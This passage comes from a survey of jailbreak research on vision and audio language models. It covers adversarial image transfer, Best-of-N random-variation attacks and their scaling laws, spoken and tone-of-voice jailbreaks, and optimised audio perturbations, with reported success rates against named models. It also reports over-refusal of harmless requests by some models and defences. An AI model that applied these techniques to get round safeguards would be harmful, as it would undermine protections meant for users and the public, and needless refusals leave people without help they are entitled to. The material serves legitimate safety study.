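The harmful request beside the image and the model's answer still keep their meaning, though, so a defence can work on those. Rando and colleagues tried Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful answers, and trained it only on text. It cut the optimised images' success rate from about 70% to between 0% and 3.8%, while the text attack still succeeded 10% of the time. The defence may have serious drawbacks, since the altered model often produced gibberish, and Chameleon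 already refused many harmless requests.

The other obvious response is to train the model on perturbed inputs. Random noise is nearly useless for this, as the linear argument predicts. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on two kinds of random noise, it still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial images wrong, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%. But the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%, and the test used the same simple kind of attack as the training.

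Protection against one kind of change may carry over only partly to another. Kuleshov and colleagues trained their gene classifier to withstand small changes to the vectors that represent DNA letters, then attacked it by replacing the letters themselves. The training raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%, far below the 94.7% it reached on unaltered sequences. A defender also can't list every possible change, because the number of images within 16/255 of a single photograph has about 228,600 digits. The model has to generalise from a tiny sample of these images, and an attacker needs to find only one on which it fails.

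Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers of small images and found that the harder a network was to fool, the fewer dimensions its accepted images filled. For the most robust network, those images still filled about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures. One of the most robust networks resisted known attacks at 8/255 on 71% of test images, and a stronger attack could lower that figure. The link between dimensions and robustness is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust.

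In the most robust networks, though, searches for the classes with the fewest dimensions sometimes began from noise and ended in a recognisable dog, deer or horse. If a vision-language model's encoder behaved like this for all images, a perturbation strong enough to change the model's answer would also have to look like something recognisable to a person. The model could then apply its values to that content.

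## Attacks without the model's weights: transfer and repeated random variation

The pixel searches of 2023 needed a model's gradients, which an outsider can't calculate for a commercial assistant because its weights are private. An attacker can instead build an image using an open model's gradients and hope that it transfers, or also works on the closed model. The attacker can also use no gradients at all and send many random variations of a request until the model answers one.

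There were good reasons to expect image jailbreaks to transfer between models. Perturbed pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others. The text suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, although Meade and colleagues (2024) have since disputed how universal such suffixes are. If image jailbreaks transferred in the same way, anyone with an open vision-language model could make a picture that jailbreaks the commercial ones.

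### More than 40 models and very little transfer

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer on more than 40 open models, 18 of them new. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that differ in their encoder, language model or training data, which let the researchers vary one part at a time. The researchers optimised each image to make a model give harmful and useful answers to a set of requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the answers that the attacked model and other models gave when shown the image.

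Every image worked on the model it was built on. The search took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had had safety training. The images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model.

A common remedy is to optimise against several models at once, so that the attack doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. The researchers tried this with three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

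They then tested cases where transfer should be easier. They took models that began with identical parts, including the same random starting values for the projector, and trained some of them on extra data. An image built on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score of the same model after three passes from about 30% to only about 40%.

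Jailbreak images built on one version of a model did not transfer at all to a second version that started from identical parts but was trained slightly differently. In the first version, the projector and the language model trained together from the start. In the second, the projector first trained alone while the language model stayed fixed.

Schaeffer and colleagues did get strong transfer when they attacked eight very similar models together and tested the image on a ninth, unless the ninth was the version with two-stage training. A real attacker would rarely have eight near copies of a commercial model. The researchers say they mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they don't claim that none can exist.

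They suggest that because an image has many more adjustable values than a short text suffix, a search may easily find an image that works against eight particular models without exploiting anything that models have in common. This would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation. They distinguish attacks on data, which all models receive in the same form, from attacks on a model's representations, the vectors it uses internally. Two models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs, but they need not store information in the same way.

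Suppose two networks give the same answers, but one stores a picture's brightness as its first number and its sharpness as its second, while the other stores them in the reverse order. Brightening the picture affects both networks in the same way, but adding five to the first stored number changes the brightness value in one network and the sharpness value in the other.

The general argument uses a network with the output f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H numbers representing the input x, and w is a list of weights. A second network stores the same numbers after a rotation, which a matrix Q describes, and adjusts its weights to match:

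(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both outputs equally. If an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the representation, the first network's output shifts by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). For the first network, the most effective δ of a given length points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw.

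For a random rotation, the share of the effect that carries over is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common length for a word vector, that is 1.2%. The chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the argument shows how transfer can fail between models that behave identically, but not how often it fails.

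Their experiments fit the argument fairly well. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers were just as damaging to the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others. Some first-layer perturbations did transfer, possibly because the networks had not yet diverged much at that layer.

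For language models, the researchers optimised 80 freely adjustable vectors placed in front of a harmful request. The vectors had little effect on unrelated models, even ones whose word vectors had the same length. The researchers then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on different data for different lengths of time, making 13 closely related versions. The attacks transferred consistently among these versions.

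Representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 between related model versions and below 0.05 between unrelated models. A second similarity measure, which ignores rotations, was worse at separating related from unrelated pairs, because some unrelated pairs scored as high as 0.99. One would expect this if unrelated models sometimes learn much the same structure but store it in different directions.

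Gupta and colleagues then tested vision-language models with text alone. They optimised a text suffix on two Prismatic models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. The choice of encoder made little difference. Text jailbreaks could therefore transfer between models in the same collection where image jailbreaks had not.

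The obstacle for images seems to be the projector. When the researchers gave several models the same pictures, no two models produced similar vectors just after the projector. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar representations again. When the researchers optimised the projected vectors directly, leaving out the encoder and projector, the attacks transferred. This fits the earlier failure with two-stage training, which changes how the projector develops. It also counts against the idea that image attacks fail to transfer simply because images offer too many choices, since projected vectors offer a huge number too. An outsider can't use this attack on a commercial service, which accepts pictures but not projected vectors.

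The distinction between data and representations is unclear for images. An image file is as much a shared input as a sentence is, and pixel perturbations do transfer between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues count images as representations because, in an adapter-based model, they reach the language model as vectors that match no word. The underlying claim, that an attack transfers when both models similarly represent what it changes, is narrower and easier to defend.

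Gupta and colleagues tested only adapter-based models, so it is uncertain whether their findings apply to newer models trained on text and images together from the start. Rando and colleagues had also failed to transfer jailbreak images between versions of Chameleon, one such model, but nobody has shown that dissimilar representations were the reason. If models trained this way represent images similarly, image jailbreaks might transfer between them more easily.

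### A claim of better transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report more success with UltraBreak, a method that steers the search away from patterns that depend on one model's response to exact pixel values. They built a single image using Qwen2-VL 7B and tested it on five other open models (Qwen-VL-Chat, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6, Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V) and three small commercial ones.

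| Test | Average success with no attack | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep's questions, five open models | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| AdvBench, five open models | 5.96% | 52.19% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open models | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Mixed questions, three commercial models | 20.00% | 32.26% |

The attack also changes the typed request, so the image doesn't account for the whole increase. With the altered text alone, four of the open models gave harmful answers to an average of 40.79% of FigStep's questions, compared with 71.83% when the image was added. Adding the image didn't raise the rate for LLaVA-1.6, which was 92.06% with the text alone and 88.25% with both. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 12.38% to 60.32%, which is much better evidence of transfer. A control with an ordinary photograph would have strengthened that evidence, because adding any picture can sometimes weaken a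 model's refusals.

The results on commercial models are more modest. Success rose from 26% to 38.78% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. None of these was its developer's strongest model, and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. The percentages suggest about 50 requests per model, so the rise for Claude would be five more answers.

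The pattern in the image began to look like fragments of letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that such shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. Something similar happened when Bailey and colleagues searched for a patch that works anywhere in a picture. If the patterns that transfer best resemble things all models recognise, they may be easier to detect than the pixel noise of 2023, though a person still couldn't read a request in them.

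Changing what a model recognises in a picture seems easier than jailbreaking the model. Cui and colleagues cite separate research on that problem, including work by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025), who claim success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. So the transfer failures so far involve pictures meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, while some other perturbations transfer between models quite well.

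### Many random versions of one request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem of transfer by attacking commercial models directly. The method randomly changes a harmful request while keeping it understandable, sends each version to the model, and stops at the first harmful answer or after N tries. In text, it changes spelling and capitalization. In images, it changes the background and the look and position of the written request. In audio, it changes the speed, pitch and volume of the spoken request and adds background sounds.

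The researchers used 159 requests from the HarmBench collection. GPT-4o judged the answers, and people checked every answer it flagged. The human check matters because a judge that makes occasional mistakes would eventually make one on almost every request if it graded thousands of answers to each. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if that information was incomplete.

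| Model | Text, 100 tries | Text, 7,200 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Speech, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 76.7% | 33% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 91.5% | 88% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 87.4% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 93.8% | 67% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 47.7% | 25% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 61.1% | 46% | 71% |

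A single unaltered typed request succeeded 0.6% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Image attacks were less effective than text attacks on all six models, so it would be hard to blame image input itself for these jailbreaks. The whole request was in the image, with only a neutral typed instruction beside it, so the result agrees with the Cisco study's finding that models often refuse an undivided request more readily when it is in an image. Speech attacks were more effective than text attacks on both Gemini models.

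### How success grows with the number of tries

If ASR is the attack success rate after N tries, written as a fraction, the results for most models roughly follow a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model and type of input. The left side is zero when every request succeeds, and b measures how quickly it shrinks.

With text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 41.2% of requests after 100 tries, 62.7% after 1,000 and 78.0% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 0.887, 0.467 and 0.249. Each tenfold increase in tries multiplies the value by about 0.53, so b is about 0.28. Using only the results up to 1,000 tries, one could multiply 0.467 by the first ratio, 0.526, and predict a success rate of 78.2% after 10,000. Across models and types of input, Hughes and colleagues' forecasts from 1,000 tries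 missed the final rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points. They were usually too low for the models easiest to jailbreak.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this slow growth comes from averaging over easy and hard requests. It also confirmed that for an individual request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. If each independent try succeeds with chance p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)ᴺ. A request with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and almost always succeeds within 1,000. A request with a 0.01% chance reaches 63% only after 10,000 tries. The average keeps rising slowly because some harder requests always remain.

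They proved that a power law with exponent b requires the density of requests whose chance of success on a single try is near p to grow like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero. When b is 0.28, the density grows like p⁻⁰·⁷², so there must be many requests that very rarely succeed. Llama 3 8B had no such group, since every request succeeded within the available tries, and its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

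*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a similar mixture in another undefended Llama model, where some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely did. Random variation succeeded 11.3% of the time with one try and 89.0% with 100. If every request had had an 11.3% chance on each try, almost all of them, rather than 89.0%, would have succeeded within 100 tries.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law itself. In his analysis the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows, so a forecast far beyond the data could be wrong. He gives the chance that one altered version of a request succeeds as

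p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a baseline barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier that varies at random from one alteration to the next, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. A model can therefore resist in two ways. It can have a high baseline barrier, which no lucky alteration removes, or a large extra barrier, which some alterations happen to avoid.

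Two of his models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, had almost the same overall barrier (3.03 and 3.07), which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 5% per try on a typical request. But the baseline part was 2.68 for Gemma and 1.81 for Qwen. If an alteration removed the extra barrier completely, Gemma's chance of giving a harmful answer would rise to about 7% and Qwen's to about 16%.

These were small open models, and Biroli mostly added noise to the vectors of typed words instead of altering pictures or sound. He also chose the noise level separately for each model, so the numbers can't be used to rank the models by safety. But the separation is useful, because two models with the same average refusal rate may need different improvements.

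### What the random changes do

Hughes and colleagues found that randomly changing a request worked much better than repeating it unaltered, even though a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. With 500 text attempts, random changes succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repetition on the three models they compared. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the chance from the choice of tokens, lowered the success rate of random text changes by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. Most of the variation that helped the attacker therefore came from the altered inputs.

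Even so, successful versions were seldom reliable. When the researchers sent them again at the usual temperature, they drew a harmful answer an average of 30% of the time in text, 25% in images and 15% in audio. The median for audio was only about 2%, so most of the successful recordings had worked largely by chance.

The researchers also looked for a single audio alteration that would work on many requests. They applied each of 480 random alterations to all the spoken requests, and none worked on more than 4% of them on either Gemini model. Combining the most promising alterations by hand raised the best result only to 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro. The researchers found no link between the subject of a request and the alterations that worked on it.

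Successful recordings were extremely sensitive to small changes. Speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same alteration cut its reliability to about a tenth. In another test, reapplying an alteration produced a recording with slightly different sample values, and the average rate of harmful answers fell from 14.57% to 9.66%. The two versions sounded identical to a person, so the model's decision can't have depended only on what the speaker said or how they said it.

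Particular alterations did not carry over between requests, but the meaning of a request still strongly affected how many tries it needed. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by number of tries, and the rankings for different models usually had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, so a request that was difficult on one model tended to be difficult on others. Rankings from text, image and audio attacks were also moderately correlated.

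This pattern fits the weak-signal hypothesis. Random changes to a request's form could sometimes push a weak signal of harm below the level needed for a refusal, most easily when the request is borderline. But the researchers did not measure any internal signal, and some requests may get through more easily for other reasons, such as the model knowing more about the subject.

### Refusing almost always

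An optimised image exploits the internals of one model, so it works repeatedly on that model and for many requests, but it usually fails on others. Repeatedly varying an input at random, such as a recording, requires no knowledge of the model and worked to some degree on every model Hughes and colleagues tried. However, this method finds occasional lapses, and an input that succeeded once may fail when the attacker sends it again.

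A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in a large test of ordinary inputs and still comply nearly every time when an optimised image accompanies the request. Keeping the weights private protects against this, and so does further training, which made the images less effective in Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues' tests. Companies that fine-tune a public model have less of this protection, because their version may be similar enough to the original for an attack built on the public weights to work, as happened with the 13 related Llama models.

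A model needs an extremely high refusal rate to withstand repeated random variation. Suppose it refuses a request 99.9% of the time and each try is independent. An attacker then has about a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, about a 63% chance within 1,000, and almost a 100% chance within 10,000. Keeping the chance below 1% over 10,000 tries would require no more than about one lapse per million tries. Asking each of 159 questions once would probably reveal no lapses in a model that fails once in a thousand tries, so such a test could not distinguish that model from one a thousand times more reliable.

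*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) examined text attacks that revise a request based on the model's earlier answers. Most successes came in the first few steps, and later steps added little. Because these attacks search for a better argument or framing, the results suggest that a recent model's remaining refusals can be fairly stable against rewording. The results don't show how the same models would respond to thousands of random variations.

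A model can have a stable character and still lapse occasionally, just as a person who is nearly always honest may sometimes lie. But a person who heard the same harmful request 10,000 times in slightly different voices would notice and become more suspicious. The model couldn't do this in these experiments because each try was a new conversation, with no record of the earlier refusals. A provider does have that record, and can slow down or block an account that sends thousands of near copies of a refused request. It has less chance to do so against an image that transfers, because the first request it receives may already succeed.

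## Spoken requests, tone of voice and altered sound

A spoken request contains the same words as a typed one, plus a voice, a tone and any noise the microphone picks up. Developers can easily test the words by having a speech synthesiser read written prompts aloud, but the other parts of a recording are harder to test.

### Written safety tests read aloud

GPT-4o processes speech with the same neural network as text. Before releasing its voice mode to the public in 2024, OpenAI needed to know whether the refusals it had trained in text would also work for speech. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company had a synthetic voice read its existing safety tests to the model, then ran its usual text classifier on transcripts of the spoken answers.

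The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with text and 93% with audio, and avoided needless refusals 81% of the time with text and 82% with audio. OpenAI concluded that refusals transferred well from text to audio. That seems fair, although unsafe answers rose from about 5% to about 7%. OpenAI also tried 27 English voices from a wide range of countries and found no difference in how the model refused.

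The system card acknowledges that the tests didn't cover unusual intonation, emotion, background noise or several people talking at once, because the synthetic voice read evenly in a quiet setting. It also reports anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, noise, echoes and interruptions while the model was speaking made it less safe. Written tests have no equivalent of these conditions, since someone typing can't, for example, interrupt a refusal halfway through.

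The 2024 results therefore support the meaning hypothesis for clear, neutral speech. They do not show what happens when a request is more persuasive, or when the voice or sound changes.

### When speech and text share representations

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, asked whether jailbreaks written for text also work when a synthetic voice reads them aloud. They argue that this depends on how similarly the model represents speech and text internally. Developers try to make these representations similar so that the model can use what it learned from text to understand speech.

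The argument rests on a bound. Take a set of prompts, and let P_text be the distribution of the model's internal states when it receives them as text, and P_audio the distribution when it hears them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two measures how different they are:

KL(P_audio ‖ P_text) = average over spoken inputs of log [P_audio(z) / P_text(z)]

Here z is an internal state. If spoken and typed prompts produce the same states equally often, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is 0. The divergence grows as it becomes easier to tell from the state alone that the prompt was spoken. If it is at most δ, then

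|Pr(harmful answer to speech) − Pr(harmful answer to text)| ≤ √(δ/2)

The later layers compute the answer from z alone, however the prompt arrived, so the answers can differ at most as much as the states do. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits that difference to √(δ/2). With δ = 0.02, the chances of a harmful answer can differ by at most 10 percentage points. With δ = 0.22 the limit is about 33 points, and once δ reaches 2 it is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A cascade has a divergence of zero as long as its transcript is accurate.

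Chen and colleagues tested four open omni-modal models and the audio version of GPT-4o on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. They used three text jailbreaks, both typed and read aloud, and five attacks designed for audio. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful and useful an answer is from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores for plain requests and for a jailbreak that uses persuasion techniques to justify the request.

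| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, spoken | Persuasive jailbreak, typed | Persuasive jailbreak, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| InteractiveOmni 8B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o audio | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

For every model except InteractiveOmni, the persuasive jailbreak worked about as well in speech as in text. The other two text jailbreaks lost more effectiveness when spoken, with average scores falling from 0.87 to 0.68 and from 0.71 to 0.45. The persuasive jailbreak read aloud averaged 0.72, compared with 0.62 for the best attack designed for audio. On a second set of requests, the scores were closer, at 0.71 and 0.68. Reading a good text jailbreak aloud is therefore at least as effective as using the specialised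 audio methods, though any advantage is modest.

The divergence estimates mostly match these results. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the estimated divergence δ was 0.02 for the persuasive jailbreak, which was no less effective in speech, and 3.33 for the jailbreak that lost the most effectiveness. For InteractiveOmni, δ was about 3 for all three jailbreaks. Across three comparisons, the correlation between divergence and successful transfer was between −0.94 and −0.96.

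Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers varied the voice and speed of the recordings to get more data points, but the points still came from only three jailbreaks or four models. The jailbreak with the highest divergence on Qwen2.5-Omni also relies on written formatting that a voice can't reproduce. Reading it aloud changed the prompt, which could have both raised the divergence and weakened the attack.

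The estimates also have a technical weakness. Chen and colleagues reduced the model's states to 15 dimensions, trained a classifier to tell spoken inputs from typed ones, and calculated δ from its confidence. This method misses any difference outside those dimensions, so the true divergence could be higher and the bound looser. The estimates are safer to treat as a rough measure of similarity than as a guarantee about any particular model.

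An attacker who can only speak to a model can still use text jailbreaks by developing them on another model first. The researchers played jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-Omni to the other four models. The persuasive ones averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the best audio-only attack. The comparison seems to favour the text jailbreaks, because they had already succeeded on a similar model, while the audio attack was tested on every request in the collection.

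### Whether good values carry over as well

Under the same bound, similarity between speech and text can also protect a model, although the paper's title presents it as a curse. If a model rarely gives harmful answers to typed requests and represents speech in nearly the same way, it should rarely give harmful answers to spoken ones. The plain requests in the table are an example, since all five models resisted them almost equally well whether they were typed or spoken.

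However, the guarantee is much weaker for refusals than for attacks, because refusals must almost never fail. Suppose δ is 0.02. A jailbreak that works 84% of the time in text must then work at least 74% of the time in speech, which is still a serious failure. Under the same bound, a model that gives a harmful answer to one typed request in a thousand could give one to as many as 10.1% of spoken requests. Keeping the extra risk to at most one percentage point would require a δ of no more than 0.0002.

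Chen and colleagues also tested directly whether a safety measure carries over from text to speech. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise harmful text from a model's internal states, then used them on speech. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of harmful inputs that a probe catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the simplest kind of probe scored 0.79 on text and 0.77 on speech. The drop was larger for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, from 0.75 to 0.65, and Qwen3-Omni, from 0.78 to 0.70, and largest for InteractiveOmni, from 0.80 to 0.62.

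On the 3B model, the persuasive jailbreak worked slightly better in speech than in text, while the probe became clearly worse at recognising harm. The two tests used different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the results match the weak-signal hypothesis, which predicts that the meaning of a request survives the change from text to speech better than the signal that it is harmful.

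InteractiveOmni keeps speech and text apart internally, but its results are weak evidence that this protects a model from text jailbreaks. When it heard the persuasive jailbreak as speech, only about 4% of its answers contained a standard refusal phrase. The answers scored low mainly because they weren't specific or convincing, which could mean that the model had not properly understood the recording, rather than that it had judged the request well. Attacks designed for audio worked about as well on it as on the other models, and one of them scored 0.69.

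On this evidence, a model's character in text, including its susceptibility to persuasive arguments, seems to carry over to speech when the model represents the two similarly. This is close to what the meaning hypothesis predicts.

### Tone of voice

A transcript of a recording keeps the words but not the way the person said them. Two people might ask how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous, one a parent calmly reading the label on a bottle and the other in tears. Their transcripts would be identical, but a good assistant should respond to them differently, which it can do only if it has access to their tone.

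*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording as a = g(x, s), where x is the text, s is the style of delivery and g is the speech synthesiser. Speech recognition recovers x and discards s, so a cascade should give the same answers for every style, apart from transcription errors. A model that processes the sound directly can be influenced by s, but it is unclear how much, since Billa's results suggested that at least one speech model relies little on pitch and loudness.

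The researchers chose five speaking styles from psychological studies of persuasion, including an authoritative voice and a warm one. They applied these styles to an existing text jailbreak that hides a request inside a story, tested it on GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives average success rates over three collections of requests, calculated from the published results where the paper gives no average.

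| Model | Typed | Neutral voice | Five styles, lowest and highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 42.5% | 48.1% | 53.6% to 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1% | 87.3% | 84.8% to 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 89.5% | 61.5% | 74.4% to 76.6% |

GPT-4o Realtime gave more harmful answers with every style than with the neutral voice, by about six to nine points on average. Gemini's results hardly changed, and three of the five styles made the attack slightly less successful. The jailbreak already worked so often on Gemini that there was little room for an increase. Yu and colleagues describe the overall gain as 10 to 20 points, which matches the result for Qwen2.5-Omni but not for either closed model. Their main comparison also reports the best of the five styles for each collection, which will usually give a higher figure even if the styles differ only by chance.

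The results for Qwen2.5-Omni are hard to interpret. On one collection, attacks in a neutral voice succeeded 56.15% of the time in one comparison and 80.3% in another. The best style reached about 84.6%, so the benefit from tone could be 28 percentage points or four. The model refused in only 13.1% of the spoken attacks that failed. In the rest, it stopped too early, repeated the same sentences endlessly, or both. The lower success rate of attacks in speech than in text therefore mostly reflects technical problems rather than the model's values.

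The paper's best-known figure, a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, comes from a different attack, which revised the request over 30 rounds. That attack reached 89.61% without any special delivery, so tone accounts for at most about nine percentage points.

Tone made almost no difference when someone asked directly for something harmful. An urgent voice raised the success rate from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, or about two and four extra answers out of 300 requests. Human speakers also recorded 20 of the story prompts. An authoritative delivery succeeded 10 percentage points more often than a plain one on both GPT-4o and Gemini, a difference of two prompts. This gives some support to the view that the effect isn't limited to synthetic voices, but the sample is too small to say much more.

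Yu and colleagues think the effect occurs because models, much like people, associate a confident or friendly voice with a speaker who deserves cooperation. This is plausible, since training on human conversation would have included many examples of people deferring to a commanding voice. But the experiments measured only the models' answers, and it may be that any departure from an ordinary voice makes harm harder for the model to detect. Kumar and colleagues found that echoes and changes of pitch, which carry no authority or warmth, could weaken refusals too. A good control would be a voice that sounds just as unusual but isn't persuasive, such as a bored or robotic one.

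Whichever explanation is right, tone seems to matter mainly when the wording has already made the model uncertain, as the weak-signal hypothesis predicts. A blatant request fails in any voice, but the right delivery can make a request inside a story succeed more often.

Any remedy has to let models respond to tone, because otherwise they would miss that a speaker is crying. A model with a stable character would let a speaker's voice affect its manner and its concern for them, but would not treat confidence as a reason to help with something harmful. Similarly, a pharmacist becomes more careful when a customer sounds afraid, but still asks for the prescription when a customer sounds authoritative.

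### Optimised changes to sound

An attacker with access to a model's weights can optimise sound samples the same way as pixels. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* distinguishes these perturbations from ordinary processing, such as compression or added music, which can also affect refusals but doesn't target a particular model.

A recording takes place over time, so an attacker can change the speech itself, add something before or after it, or put a sound in the background. An image has a fixed frame, so anything added has to cover or alter what is already there. But a short delay between a loudspeaker and a microphone might spoil an audio perturbation that has to line up with particular syllables.

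A single limit on how much each value can change is also less reliable at keeping changes unnoticed in sound than in images, because a loud sound covers a quieter one close to it in pitch and time. A faint hiss that disappears under a word may be obvious in the pause that follows, so a limit that keeps a change inaudible in one recording may not do so in another.

Some speech models convert sound into tokens from a fixed list, as Chameleon does with pictures. A slight change to the sound then has no effect unless it changes at least one token. This removes part of the advantage that continuous inputs give an attacker, but it doesn't make a model safe. The taxonomy includes an attack that searches over the speech tokens and then turns the result back into sound, though it requires access to the model's weights.

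*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Kim, Dingeto and colleagues, 2025) reported that harmless-sounding recordings could make models produce harmful text. The first version of the paper claimed a success rate above 86%. The February 2026 revision gives 86.7% as the average for a preparatory step on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Depending on the judge, the complete attack succeeded on average 70.5% to 80.9% of the time on AdvBench and 46.4% to 74.8% on JailbreakBench.

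These rates are still high, but they come from only 23 AdvBench requests and five open models, and the attacker had full access to each model's gradients. The choice of judge also made a large difference. For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the StrongREJECT judge counted 78.3% of the attacks as successful, while the safety classifier Llama Guard counted all of them, a difference of five answers out of 23.

The claim that listeners noticed nothing wrong needs more caution. Six people were asked whether each recording sounded like the harmless phrase, and they always said yes. Someone could say yes to a recording full of static if the words were still clear. For the smallest changes that Kim and colleagues tested, a standard measure of intelligibility averaged about 0.70, compared with close to 1 for an undamaged recording. The listeners evidently heard no harmful message, but they may well have heard noise.

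Unlike most of the other attacks, this one uses an audible question that is harmless. The model has nothing to refuse until it begins to produce the harmful answer, so its character could only show in how it responds to its own words. The content of the answer still had some influence on whether the attack worked. The attack was less successful on JailbreakBench, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's more explicit requests, such as those involving violence or exploitation. Even a meaningless perturbation seems less effective at getting a model to produce the worst material.

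Kim and colleagues imagine an attacker hiding such a sound in a popular video, where it would reach the voice assistants of everyone who plays it. They didn't test whether the recordings still work after compression, through a loudspeaker, in a noisy room, or on a model whose weights the attacker doesn't have. The failures of image jailbreaks to transfer between models are a reason to doubt that the recordings would work on such a model, though sound may behave differently.

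### What attacks and defences cost

Most studies report only how often an attack works. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* also measured how long each attack takes and how much the defences interfere with ordinary use. The researchers gave ten open models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as speech, and used 100 harmless ones to count needless refusals. The two defences they compared were VoiceShield, a separate classifier that checks the spoken request before the model receives it, and a written instruction telling the model to be careful.

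| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Cautionary instruction | Time per request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 3.3 s |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 10.7 s |
| Request inside a story or role | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% | 11.9 s |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% | 11.2 s |
| Up to 20 voices and ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% | 74.8 s |
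| Up to 20 alterations of the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% | 58.5 s |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% | |

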